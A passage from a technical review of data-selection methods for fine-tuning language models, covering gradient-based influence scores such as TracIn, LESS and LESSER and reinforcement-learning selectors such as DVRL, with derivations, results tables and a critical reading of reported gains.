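where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Without $H^{-1}$, this is the inner product from the one-step formula with a minus sign. The inverse Hessian brings in the other training examples. Where they hold the parameters firmly in place, extra weight on $z$ moves the model only a little, and where they exert little hold it moves the model further.

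Removing one of $n$ examples is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the formula estimates leave-one-out value without retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched what happened when they removed examples and retrained. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neither is true of a language model. The Hessian is also a problem because it has about 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by computing only its products with vectors, but these products still add a lot of computation to each estimate.

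Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, got rid of the Hessian by asking a different question. Their method, TracIn, adds up how much the loss on $q$ fell at each step that used $z$. If every step uses one example, these amounts summed over all training examples equal the total fall in the loss on $q$. Replaying every step is impractical, so the usable version applies the one-step formula at $k$ saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

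$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(\theta_i; z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_i; q).$$

This sum can be computed even if $z$ was not in the training data. Garima and colleagues note that it can also be interpreted as the effect $z$ would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. The sum can therefore be used for selection as well as explanation, because a selector has to score examples before the model trains on them.

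Garima and colleagues mostly used TracIn to find labeling errors. An example's score against itself is the squared size of its gradient, so mislabeled examples, which tend to have large gradients, usually rank near the top. After they changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the first fifth of their ranking contained more than 80% of the errors, compared with less than half for influence functions. The same large gradients cause the outlier problem, because they can also push mislabeled examples up a ranking by inner product.

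On a small digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. Language model training is further from the assumptions behind these predictions. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls it unrealistic to assume one example per step and plain gradient descent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

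Influence functions undervalue duplicates, as leave-one-out value does, while TracIn gives each copy the score it would get alone. Xia and colleagues concede that a selector based on scores like TracIn's treats the second copy as though it would help as much as the first. Duplicates therefore still need to be removed beforehand.

### How LESS works

LESS adapts TracIn to choose fine-tuning data for a language model. The first difficulty is that the scores depend on the model's checkpoints, which depend on the training data that the scores are supposed to select. Xia and colleagues get around this with a warm-up, in which they train the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, or passes through the data, and save a checkpoint after each. They use these four checkpoints in place of the ones that training on the selected data would produce.

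To save computation, LESS uses LoRA, a method that freezes the model's original parameters and trains small added matrices. LESS computes gradients only for these matrices, which for Llama 2 7B have 135 million parameters, less than 2% of the model's size.

The next step corrects for the optimizer. The one-step formula assumes that a step follows the gradient, but developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which rescales it. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\Gamma$ with

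$$\Gamma(z, \theta) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}},$$

where $m$ and $v$ include the gradient of $z$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Coordinates that regularly have large gradients therefore count for less. If $v$ were (1, 100) in the example above, Adam would divide the second coordinate by 10. Leaving aside the running average in $m$, the candidates would become (0.6, 0.08) and (3, 1), with cosines of 0.99 and 0.95. Two candidates that looked very different would be nearly tied. LESS takes $m$ and $v$ from the warm-up, uses $\Gamma$ for each pool example and keeps the plain gradient for the trusted examples, since the model never takes a step on those.

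Even these gradients are too large to store. At two bytes per number, the gradients for 270,000 examples at four checkpoints would fill about 290 terabytes. LESS multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix of +1s and −1s to shrink it to 8,192 numbers. Such projections approximately preserve inner products (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). The projected gradients take up 17.7 gigabytes, and the developer can reuse them for any new trusted set.

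The last step compares the features. The trusted set may cover several subtasks, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU. For each subtask $j$ and checkpoint $i$, LESS averages the trusted gradients into $\bar g_{j,i}$ and computes

$$\text{score}(z, j) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\bigl(\bar g_{j,i},\, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\bigr),$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$. An example's final score is its highest over the subtasks, and LESS keeps the top 5% of the pool. This is the doubly greedy rule again, applied to subtasks.

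### The original results

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on language models from 2023. The pool had about 270,000 instructions, and the trusted sets were tiny. The one for TyDiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, had nine examples.

| Model and test | Full pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
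| Llama 2 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, TyDiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, BIG-Bench Hard | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B, TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the full pool in five. On MMLU, however, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B scored higher without any fine-tuning (55.3 and 62.4) than after training on the selected data. For grade-school mathematics, training on the full pool still worked better than training on 5% of it, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the pool's many relevant examples. Later independent tests of LESS have given more mixed results.

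LESS's selections reflected more than surface resemblance. For a trusted question in Bengali, the methods based on word statistics and hidden states both picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, including hate speech detection. LESS picked an English example that required answering a question from a given passage, the skill that TyDiQA tests.

The warm-up mattered more than anything else Xia and colleagues varied. With gradients from the untuned Llama 2 7B, the average over the three tests was 46.2, barely above random selection's 46.0. A warm-up on 5% of the pool raised it to 49.3, and a warm-up on the whole pool raised it to 50.5. The untuned model had no Adam averages, so these gains combine the effects of the warm-up and the Adam correction. But the correction alone made less difference, since plain gradients still averaged 49.7 after a warm-up on the whole pool.

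A smaller model can sometimes score the examples for a larger one. Data selected with Llama 2 7B also worked for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Selections made with three much smaller Pythia models did not carry over to Llama 2 7B, which scored between 48.7 and 53.0 on TyDiQA after training on them and 52.7 after training on random data. Computing the pool's gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, while the final comparison took less than a minute.

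### Estimating gradients from landmarks

Influence Distillation, the method of Nikdan and colleagues, began as an attempt to improve on the first-order formula. It gives each of the $N$ pool examples a weight $w_i$ and solves

$$\min_{w}\; -p^\top w + \frac{\eta}{2}\, w^\top K w + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = N.$$

Here $p_i$ is the agreement between the gradient of example $i$ and the trusted gradient, and the matrix $K$ uses the curvature of the trusted loss to describe how pairs of examples interact. In principle, $K$ can lower the value of a second example that moves the model the same way as the first. The constraints and the penalty $\lambda$ are there because the unconstrained solution had negative and very large weights. In a small test, those weights stopped being valid after one training step.

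In practice, the learning rate is so small that Nikdan and colleagues drop $K$. The solution to the simplified problem gives positive weights to the examples with the highest $p_i$ and zero to the rest. They tune $\lambda$ until exactly the desired number of examples has a positive weight, then train on those examples unweighted, because using the weights did not improve results. The method therefore ranks examples by gradient agreement, as LESS does, and no longer discounts redundant ones.

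The main advantage of Nikdan and colleagues' method is speed. It computes full gradients for only 4,096 randomly chosen examples, called landmarks, in a pool of 200,000. It also computes an embedding for every example, which takes little compute and records how the output of the model's first four blocks changes when the parameters move in random directions. If an example's embedding is about 0.7 times landmark A's plus 0.3 times landmark B's, its score is 0.7 times A's score plus 0.3 times B's. For example, if A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.1, the example scores 0.38.

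Influence Distillation selected 10,000 examples for each of six tasks. Its average gain over uniform random selection was 2.3 points for Llama 2 7B, 0.8 for Llama 3.2 3B, 6.5 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.2 for Qwen2.5 3B. The 6.5-point gain comes almost entirely from the reading test SQuAD, where the score rose from 16.5 to 54.4 with a standard deviation of 13 points. That model's average gain on the other five tasks was about 0.2. RDS+, the hidden-state method, did better than Influence Distillation on Llama 3.2 3B and worse on the other three models. It needed about three times as much computation to select the data, not counting the warm-up on 10,000 examples that Influence Distillation requires.

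### Gradients from the output layer

*LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) removes both the warm-up and the compute-heavy backward pass. Computing a gradient normally takes a forward pass, which turns the input into predictions, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers to find how each parameter affected the loss. LESSER uses only the gradient of the output layer, which can be computed from the forward pass alone.

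The output layer multiplies the last hidden state $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ to get one number $a_t[i]$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities $\pi_t$. If the correct token is $y_t$, its loss is

$$\ell_t = -a_t[y_t] + \log \sum_{i} e^{a_t[i]}.$$

The derivative with respect to $a_t[i]$ is the predicted probability $\pi_t[i]$, minus 1 if $i$ is the correct token. Since $a_t[i]$ is row $i$ of $W$ times $h_t$, multiplying by $h_t$ gives the derivative for that row. Summing over tokens gives

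$$\nabla_{W} L = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\pi_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^\top,$$

where $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 in the position of the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The weights $\alpha_t$ pick out the tokens of the response in supervised fine-tuning. The forward pass has already produced both $\pi_t$ and $h_t$, so no backward pass is necessary.

The formula also shows that gradient agreement depends on the examples' answers as well as their resemblance. For one token from each of two examples, the inner product of the gradients is the inner product of the hidden states times the inner product of the prediction errors, $\pi_t - e_{y_t}$. Suppose the model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trusted answer is the first token. The error is then (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A pool example with the same hidden state and the same answer has the same error, so the inner product of the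 two errors is 0.38. If the pool answer is the second token instead, its error is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) and the inner product is −0.42. Comparing only the hidden states would give both pool examples the same score.

This clean separation depends on the examples sharing answer tokens. For the pool problem 1/2 + 1/3, the correct answer 5/6 and the wrong answer 2/5 both differ from the trusted answer 3/4, so the output layer's gradient may be of little use in telling which is right.

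LESSER projects the output-layer gradient to 8,192 numbers, as LESS does, and otherwise keeps the selection rule unchanged. Zhang and colleagues calculate that extracting the features takes 9.7 times fewer arithmetic operations than LESS with four checkpoints. They estimate that extraction for a pool of 197,196 examples would take 3.2 hours on one A100, compared with 56.2 hours for LESS. When 1,000 to 10,000 examples are selected, feature extraction accounts for at least 97% of the operations LESS needs for extraction and final training combined, so the reduction applies to nearly all of the computation.

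They then fine-tuned four models on five tasks with three budgets, for 60 comparisons. The average absolute gap between LESSER's and LESS's scores was 1.3 points. The gap was 2.2 points to RDS+ and 2.6 to random selection.

A small absolute gap shows that two methods score similarly, but not which one scores higher. A method that always scored 1.3 points below LESS would have the same gap. In the scores that Zhang and colleagues list, LESSER averages 0.2 points below LESS and 2.1 points above random selection. The advantage over random selection falls to 1.4 points without one comparison, in which OLMo 3 7B scored 28.7 in mathematics after training on random data and 73.6 with LESSER. LESSER scored higher than random selection in 38 of the 60 cases and lower in 20. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average difference was close to zero.

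LESSER's scores predict the loss on the trusted set. Zhang and colleagues repeated Nayak and colleagues' test with ten bands of the pool. The rank correlation between a band's position and the resulting trusted loss averaged 0.71 for LESSER, 0.89 for LESS and 0.06 for RDS+. Yet RDS+ often matched the gradient methods on the final tests and beat them in several, so predicting the trusted loss better did not reliably lead to a better test score.

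LESSER scores with the untuned model, while LESS uses LoRA gradients, the Adam correction and four warm-up checkpoints, so comparing them also doesn't isolate the effect of the output layer. LESSER does surprisingly well without a warm-up, given how little LESS achieved without one in 2024. But the two experiments differ in pool, selection rule and form of fine-tuning, so they don't settle whether a warm-up is still worth the extra training.

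### Different examples, similar batches

LESSER and LESS reach similar scores with largely different data. When each selected 5,000 examples for Llama 2 7B, the two selections shared between 214 and 505 examples, depending on the task. Two random selections of that size would share about 127. The median rank correlation between individual examples' output-layer and full-gradient scores was 0.52 across 20 model-task pairs. Adding half of the model's other blocks to the calculation raised the median only to 0.65.

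Training, however, uses the average gradient of a batch. Two examples with gradients (1, 5) and (1, −5) each have a cosine of only 0.20 with the trusted gradient (1, 0), but their average equals the trusted gradient. The pair (1, 3) and (1, −3) has the same average. Two selectors can therefore choose different examples and still move the model in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with batches of 128. They first subtracted the average gradient of a random batch, because any two batches from the pool agree strongly, with a median cosine of 0.81 even when both are random. After the subtraction, agreement was 0.29 between LESSER and LESS batches, 0.53 between two different batches from the same LESS selection, 0.03 between RDS+ and LESS batches, and almost zero between random and LESS batches. LESSER thus reproduces a good part of the direction that LESS selects for, but clearly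 not all of it.

One reason is that the output layer and the rest of the network tend to favor the same examples. In 19 of the 20 pairs, the top tenth of examples by output-layer score also had above-average agreement in the other layers. It may also help that, with either method, more than 80% of the total reduction in trusted loss came in the first 10 of 80 steps, when the model was still close to the untuned model that LESSER uses for scoring.

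### Replacing the loss with preferences or rewards

All of these scores select for low loss on the trusted answers. Xia and colleagues found that a lower loss did not always mean higher accuracy, especially on tasks that call for long responses. A question may also have many good answers, but the loss rewards only the one in the trusted set. Since the one-step derivation works for any objective with a gradient, a developer can replace the loss with one closer to the real goal.

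ROSE does this with a reward based on preferences between responses. A separate method, ProDS, also uses preferences. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProDS*, have two models answer each trusted prompt and ask GPT-4 which answer is better. They then take the gradient of the direct preference optimization loss,

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

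where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ a scaling constant and $P_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed earlier version of the model. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer $y^+$ more likely relative to the rejected answer $y^-$. ProDS also reverses some pairs, so that their gradients represent a change for the worse. A pool example scores well if its ordinary training gradient agrees with the first kind of gradient and disagrees with the second.

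On Llama 2 7B, ProDS scored 50.8 on MMLU and 56.6 on TyDiQA, only 0.6 and 0.4 points above LESS. LESS's own scores vary by about as much between runs. Guo and colleagues expected little gain on MMLU because its responses are single letters, which leave almost no room for preferences. They report larger gains on BIG-Bench Hard, whose answers include reasoning.

When the language model itself learns by reinforcement, rewards are the natural objective. Each pool example is then a problem for which the model writes several responses, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the influence of an example as the effect of removing it on the final reward, and approximates this effect to first order. LESSER covers this case by multiplying the gradient of each response by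 its advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the problem. If all responses earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and so is the problem's score.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such scores can detect useless rewards. They took 512 mathematics problems, had Qwen3-8B-Base write 64 responses to each, and replaced the rewards for half of the problems with coin flips. The trusted set was 43 problems from a mathematics contest. Of the 128 problems that LESSER selected, 38 (29.7%) had corrupted rewards, compared with 35 for full gradients and an expected 64 for random selection. The number rose to 111 with a common rule of thumb, choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, because coin flips make the model appear to solve every problem at that rate. The gradient scores did better because random rewards don't push the model in a consistent direction.

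In a second experiment, the target task was Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a given number by arithmetic, which made up only 11.8% of the pool. Zhang and colleagues selected 256 problems every ten training steps. LESSER reached the same final accuracy as GradAlign, which uses full gradients, and cut the scoring time per round from 63 minutes to 18. It matched the final accuracy of random selection in 15 steps, 70% fewer than random selection took. Part of that reduction reflects the makeup of the pool, since a random draw of 256 problems contained only about 30 Countdown puzzles.

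## Selectors trained by reinforcement learning

Gradient scores estimate the effect of one small training step. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a selector for how well a model does on the trusted set after training on the selected examples. The drawbacks are that each reward usually takes some training to compute, and that it applies to a whole set of choices, so it is hard to tell which examples helped.

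### How DVRL works

Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning (DVRL), which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains two models together. The predictor learns the task. The value network reads a pool example with its label and gives the probability $w_i$ of keeping it, which also serves as the example's score. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 examples from the pool and compute a keep-probability for each.
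2. Flip a weighted coin for each example, so that $s_i = 1$ (keep) with probability $w_i$ and $s_i = 0$ (drop) otherwise.
3. Train the predictor for 200 steps on the kept examples.
4. Measure its loss $L$ on the trusted set and compare it with $\delta$, a moving average of the losses from earlier rounds.
5. If $L$ is below $\delta$, make the choices of this round more likely. If it is above, make them less likely.

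The coin flips rule out ordinary differentiation. A slightly higher $w_i$ usually produces exactly the same subset and now and then a different one, so the loss of any single round has no useful slope with respect to $w_i$. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, works with the average loss over all possible selections, which does change smoothly. Write $\pi_\phi(s)$ for the probability that a value network with parameters $\phi$ produces the selection $s$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the average loss is

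$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\phi}[L(s)] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\phi}\bigl[L(s)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(s)\bigr].$$

The right side is again an average over selections, so a single random selection gives a fair, though noisy, estimate of it. The loss enters only as a number, and nobody has to differentiate it. With the moving average subtracted, the update is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta\,(L - \delta)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(s), \qquad \log \pi_\phi(s) = \sum_i \bigl[s_i \log w_i + (1 - s_i)\log(1 - w_i)\bigr],$$

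where $\beta$ sets the size of the step.

To follow one step by hand, replace the value network with a separate adjustable number for each example, its logit $z_i$, and let $w_i = 1/(1 + e^{-z_i})$. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to $z_i$ is then simply $s_i - w_i$. Suppose there are two examples, both with probability 0.5, and the coins keep only the first. The loss is 0.8, the moving average is 1.0, and the step size is 1. Each logit changes by $-(0.8 - 1.0)(s_i - w_i)$:

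| Example | $s_i - w_i$ | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (kept) | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.525 |
| Second (dropped) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.475 |

The second example becomes less likely, although the only evidence against it is that the model did well without it.

Without the moving average, the step would multiply by 0.8 instead of −0.2. The first example's probability would fall to about 0.40, even though keeping it led to a better result than usual. Such mistakes cancel out over many rounds, but they make learning much slower. They cancel out because $s_i - w_i$ averages zero, so subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average update. Yoon and colleagues give each new loss a weight of 1/20 in the moving average, so after this round $\delta$ would fall from 1.0 to 0.99.

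### DVRL's results

The clearest test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Yoon and colleagues gave 40% of the training images wrong labels and used 1,000 correctly labeled images as the trusted set. In one version, they spread the wrong labels uniformly over the classes. In the other, they used a smaller network and gave all the mislabeled images the same label ("background" noise).

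| Trained on | Accuracy, uniform noise | Accuracy, background noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted set only | 9.94 | 8.06 |
| Noisy pool | 50.66 | 37.82 |
| Noisy pool, then trusted set | 54.52 | 54.23 |
| Noisy pool with Learning to Reweight | 61.34 | 59.30 |
| Noisy pool with DVRL | 66.56 | 60.77 |
| The correct 60% of the pool | 74.55 | 63.50 |
| Whole pool without errors | 78.32 | 68.12 |

With uniform noise, DVRL recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that separates training on the noisy pool from training on its correct part. It also did better than using the trusted images directly as extra training data, so the same 1,000 images were worth more as a guide to selection. Its lead over Learning to Reweight, which sets the weights of each batch by differentiating the trusted-set loss, was 5.2 points with uniform noise but only 1.5 with background noise. (Yoon and colleagues put DVRL's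 loss relative to noise-free training at 7.99 points. That is the distance from the correct 60%; the distance from the noise-free pool was 11.76.)

DVRL came closer to matching training on only correctly labelled data when the predictor was a pretrained network with only its last layer trainable. On CIFAR-10 with half of the labels wrong, accuracy was 38.3% after training on the whole noisy pool, 82.3% with DVRL, and 82.4% after training on only the correctly labelled half.

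DVRL also helped with irrelevant data. On the skin-lesion task from the Data Shapley experiments, it reached 44.8%, compared with 37.8% for Data Shapley. Another test used data from three types of store to forecast sales for a fourth. The predictor was XGBoost, which builds decision trees and gives no gradient for a selector to compare. DVRL cut the percentage error for the hardest store type from 0.77 to 0.36, still well above the 0.09 from training on that type's own past sales.

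All of these experiments used images or tables, except for spam detection in emails and text messages, which used a very small classifier that relies on word counts. None of the models generated text. DVRL shows that trusted-set rewards can train a selector, but it is little direct evidence about fine-tuning a language model. The computation is also harder to justify at the scale of a language model. For a small image network, Yoon and colleagues needed up to 4 hours to train on the whole pool and up to 8 more for DVRL.

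### Giving each example its share of the credit

A DVRL round produces one reward for 2,000 keep-or-drop choices, so it reveals little about any one of them. In a simplified case, suppose every keep-probability is 0.5, each example has its own logit, and keeping an example raises the trusted-set loss by a small amount $a$ if the example is bad and lowers it by the same amount if it is good. With a step size of 1, an example's logit moves $a/4$ in the right direction on average. The other 1,999 choices add a random error of about $\sqrt{1999}\, a/4$, which is 45 times as large. The signal would match the noise after about 2,000 rounds.

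The value network avoids this problem by sharing its parameters among all examples. If 40% of the batch is mislabeled and the network can already distinguish those examples from the rest, they share a single adjustable probability. In the same calculation, the signal from one round is then about half as large as the noise, and after four rounds the two are about equal. DVRL can therefore learn a general rule, such as dropping images whose labels don't fit, far more easily than the worth of a single example. However, the value network must be able to express the rule. To reject 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 while keeping other fraction problems, it would need to encode something about adding fractions.

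Another solution is to give each example a reward of its own. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Data Usage via Differentiable Rewards*, first tried using accuracy at the end of training as the reward. It was so noisy that their selector could not match simpler rules. It was also slow: in an earlier experiment of that kind by other researchers, training the selector took 80 times as long as training the model once. They replaced this reward with gradient agreement,

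$$R(x, y) = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_{t-1}; x, y) \cdot \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t),$$

where $J$ is the average loss on the trusted set. An example earns a positive reward if its gradient before the training step points the same way as the trusted gradient after it. A scoring network with parameters $\psi$ gives each example a probability $p_\psi(x, y)$ and learns from these rewards by REINFORCE while the main model trains.

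The same rule follows from the bilevel problem. The parameters $\theta_t$ depend on the scoring network, because its probabilities determined how much each example counted in the last step. Applying the chain rule to that step, and ignoring the network's influence on all earlier steps, gives

$$\nabla_\psi J(\theta_t) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_\psi}\bigl[R(x, y)\, \nabla_\psi \log p_\psi(x, y)\bigr].$$

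Lowering the trusted-set loss by gradient descent is therefore approximately REINFORCE with gradient agreement as the reward. The approximation leaves out delayed effects, so an example gets no credit for making later examples easier to learn.

Computing a separate gradient for every example in a batch would be slow. For image classification, Wang and colleagues instead shift the parameters a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along the trusted gradient $v$ and measure how much each example's loss changes:

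$$v \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y) \approx \frac{\ell(\theta + \epsilon v; x, y) - \ell(\theta; x, y)}{\epsilon}.$$

The extra computation is then mostly one more forward pass. Training took about 1.5 times as long as usual for images and twice as long for translation.

Wang and colleagues' method beat uniform sampling in all eight of their comparisons, though usually by little. Accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.5% to 77.2% on the much larger image dataset ImageNet. In the translation experiments, the selector chose among eight languages to improve translation into English from a language with little data. The gains in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, ranged from 0.03 points for Belarusian to 1.27 for Galician. For Azerbaijani, a simple rule based partly on shared vocabulary scored 11.18, against 10.74 for the learned selector, and starting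 the selector from that rule raised its score to 11.84.

*Reinforced Curriculum Learning on Pre-trained Neural Machine Translation Models* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) rewards a selector for one choice at a time. Zhao and colleagues started with a Chinese-to-English model that had stopped improving and looked for sentence pairs in its training data that were worth repeating. The selector is given 16 random pairs, described by features such as length, word rarity and the model's current loss, and picks one. The model takes a single training step on that pair, and the reward is the fall in its perplexity on the trusted set. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward for each possible choice, which gives the selector a steadier signal than the raw measurements. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 selector by Kumar and colleagues, which sorted the data into bins by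 estimated noise and learned which bin to take the next batch from.

After two rounds of selection, BLEU rose by 0.59 to 0.90 points on four datasets. Selecting the least noisy pairs using 500 trusted sentences raised it by 0.12 to 0.38. The comparison isn't quite even, because the noise rule kept 20% of the data while the learned selector kept one pair in 16 and then one in 128. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test further training on random subsets of the same sizes, so some of the gain may come from how they continued training rather than from the choice of sentences.

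### Choosing clusters for a language model

Fine-tuning a language model takes too long to repeat for thousands of keep-or-drop experiments. Jha and colleagues reduced the number of choices by grouping the pool into 64 clusters of texts with similar embeddings. The selector starts with nothing and adds one cluster at a time until it reaches the budget. After each addition, a 600-million-parameter proxy model trains on a sample of the chosen clusters, and the change in its loss on the trusted set determines the reward.

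The sign needs care, because an increase in loss is a change for the worse. Jha and colleagues first transform the loss with $f(L) = 5 - 2\ln(2L)$, which rises as the loss falls. The reward for adding a cluster is

$$r = f(L_{\text{after}}) - f(L_{\text{before}}) = 2 \ln \frac{L_{\text{before}}}{L_{\text{after}}}.$$

The reward is positive when the loss falls. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 gives a reward of 0.45, and so does a fall from 0.5 to 0.4, because the reward depends only on the ratio of the two losses. The logarithm means that small improvements still receive a noticeable reward when the loss is low.

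If $L_t$ is the loss after $t$ clusters, the rewards from $H$ additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \bigl[f(L_{t+1}) - f(L_t)\bigr] = f(L_H) - f(L_0).$$

Each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward depends only on the final subset. Suppose the loss is 2.0 at the start, 1.0 after adding either cluster A or cluster B, and 0.8 with both. The selector receives a reward of 1.39 for whichever cluster it adds first and 0.45 for the other, but the total is 1.83 in either order. The separate rewards can help the selector learn which additions are useful, though they also depend on what it has already chosen.

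The task is therefore a search for one good set, although it looks like a sequence of decisions. One of the algorithms that Jha and colleagues tested discounts each later reward by a further 1%, but choosing four clusters takes only four steps, so this lowers the weight of the last reward by only 3%. The cancellation also assumes that the loss of each intermediate set has the same value both times it appears. If the proxy trains on a set twice, random differences between the runs remain in the total.

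Those differences could be large, because the proxy trains only briefly, making two passes over 64 examples from each cluster. With four clusters, Jha and colleagues' settings give 256 examples and about eight parameter updates. The final model trains for four passes on all the selected data, about 50,000 examples for their largest dataset. The rewards are useful only if the clusters that help a small model in its first few steps also help a larger model over thousands of steps.

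### Policies and searches

Jha and colleagues compared several ways of learning from these rewards. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total reward that will follow from adding each remaining cluster. It usually adds the cluster with the highest estimate, but sometimes adds a random one to explore. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that gives the probability of adding each cluster, and limits how much each update can change those probabilities. A critic estimates the reward to expect from the current subset, which serves the same purpose as DVRL's moving average. In the "warm-start" version, the critic first learns from the rewards of single clusters.

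Two variants are meant to make better use of the rewards. Random network distillation (RND) adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar subsets. The bonus encourages exploration but also changes the goal, since the total reward no longer depends only on how good the final subset is. DynaDQN trains four small networks to predict rewards and uses their predictions as extra training data for the DQN when the four agree closely enough.

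The last method, CLIMB-Disc, does not learn a policy. It adapts CLIMB, a method for mixing pretraining data that tests random mixtures, trains a predictor on the results and uses the predictor to choose what to test next. CLIMB-Disc applies this procedure to sets of clusters. In each of 50 rounds, it draws 128 untested sets, predicts their rewards and measures the 32 with the highest predicted rewards. The new measurements improve the predictor, which makes the final choice from the sets already seen. Jha and colleagues describe this as a form of Bayesian search. Over the 50 rounds, it measures 1,600 sets, or 0.25% of the 635,376 possible sets of four clusters.

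All the tests used classification tasks, with MobileLLM-1.5B as the final model. The tasks were judging whether one text follows from another (ANLI), classifying the sentiment of app reviews (GooglePlay), detecting hate speech in comments (MetaHate), and answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). Each selected subset was nominally 5% of the pool. Top-Loss and Bottom-Loss keep the examples on which the proxy has the highest and lowest loss, respectively, and Random-Search keeps the best-scoring of the random cluster sets it tries.

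| Method | ANLI | MMLU | GooglePlay | MetaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 64.76 | 49.38 | 68.10 | 83.20 |
| Random | 54.20 | 40.90 | 58.30 | 72.60 |
| Top-Loss | 57.40 | 37.34 | 21.90 | 84.00 |
| Bottom-Loss | 57.10 | 22.96 | 22.60 | 77.80 |
| Random-Search | 55.61 | 43.71 | 59.30 | 72.60 |
| DQN | 57.60 | 44.27 | 65.60 | 69.40 |
| DQN + RND | 35.30 | 44.18 | 63.76 | 70.91 |
| PPO | 54.20 | 44.80 | 62.32 | 60.85 |
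| PPO + warm start | 56.24 | 44.19 | 60.24 | 87.95 |
| PPO + RND | 55.80 | 45.68 | 56.52 | 59.50 |
| DynaDQN | 52.96 | 45.11 | 61.94 | 50.50 |
| CLIMB-Disc | 53.83 | 41.73 | 68.40 | 94.01 |

### What the scores support

The table contradicts Jha and colleagues' claim that all of their reinforcement learning policies consistently outperform the random and heuristic baselines. The six policies (every method from DQN to DynaDQN) beat the random subset in 15 of 24 cases, tied once and lost eight times. On MetaHate, five of the six scored below random. Averaged over the four datasets, only DQN and warm-start PPO beat random selection. MMLU was the only dataset where every policy beat both Random and Random-Search, and the margin over Random-Search there was 0.5 to 2.0 points.

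The full pool beat the best selected subset by 7.2 points on ANLI and 3.7 on MMLU. On GooglePlay, the best subset was 0.3 points ahead, which is too little to mean much without repeated runs. On MetaHate, accuracy rose from 83.20 with the full pool to 94.01 with the selected subset. But CLIMB-Disc chose that subset through search guided by a predictor, so the gain supports that method and doesn't show that a learned policy works.

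The gain may not reflect better detection of hate speech either. Most of the selected examples were labeled "not hate speech", as were more than 90% of the validation examples. If the test set has a similar balance, a model that always answers "not hate speech" would also score above 90%. With a trusted set this unbalanced, a selector can earn a high reward by teaching the model to give the common answer. Jha and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of noise, but accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Measuring the share of hateful comments that the model catches would show which one is right.

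Warm-start PPO's second-place score on MetaHate, 87.95, is also less reliable than it looks. It matches the 88.0 that the method scored with a 125-million-parameter proxy in a separate comparison of proxies, but the main experiments were supposed to use a 600-million-parameter proxy. With that larger proxy, the method scored 73.1, only half a point better than random selection.

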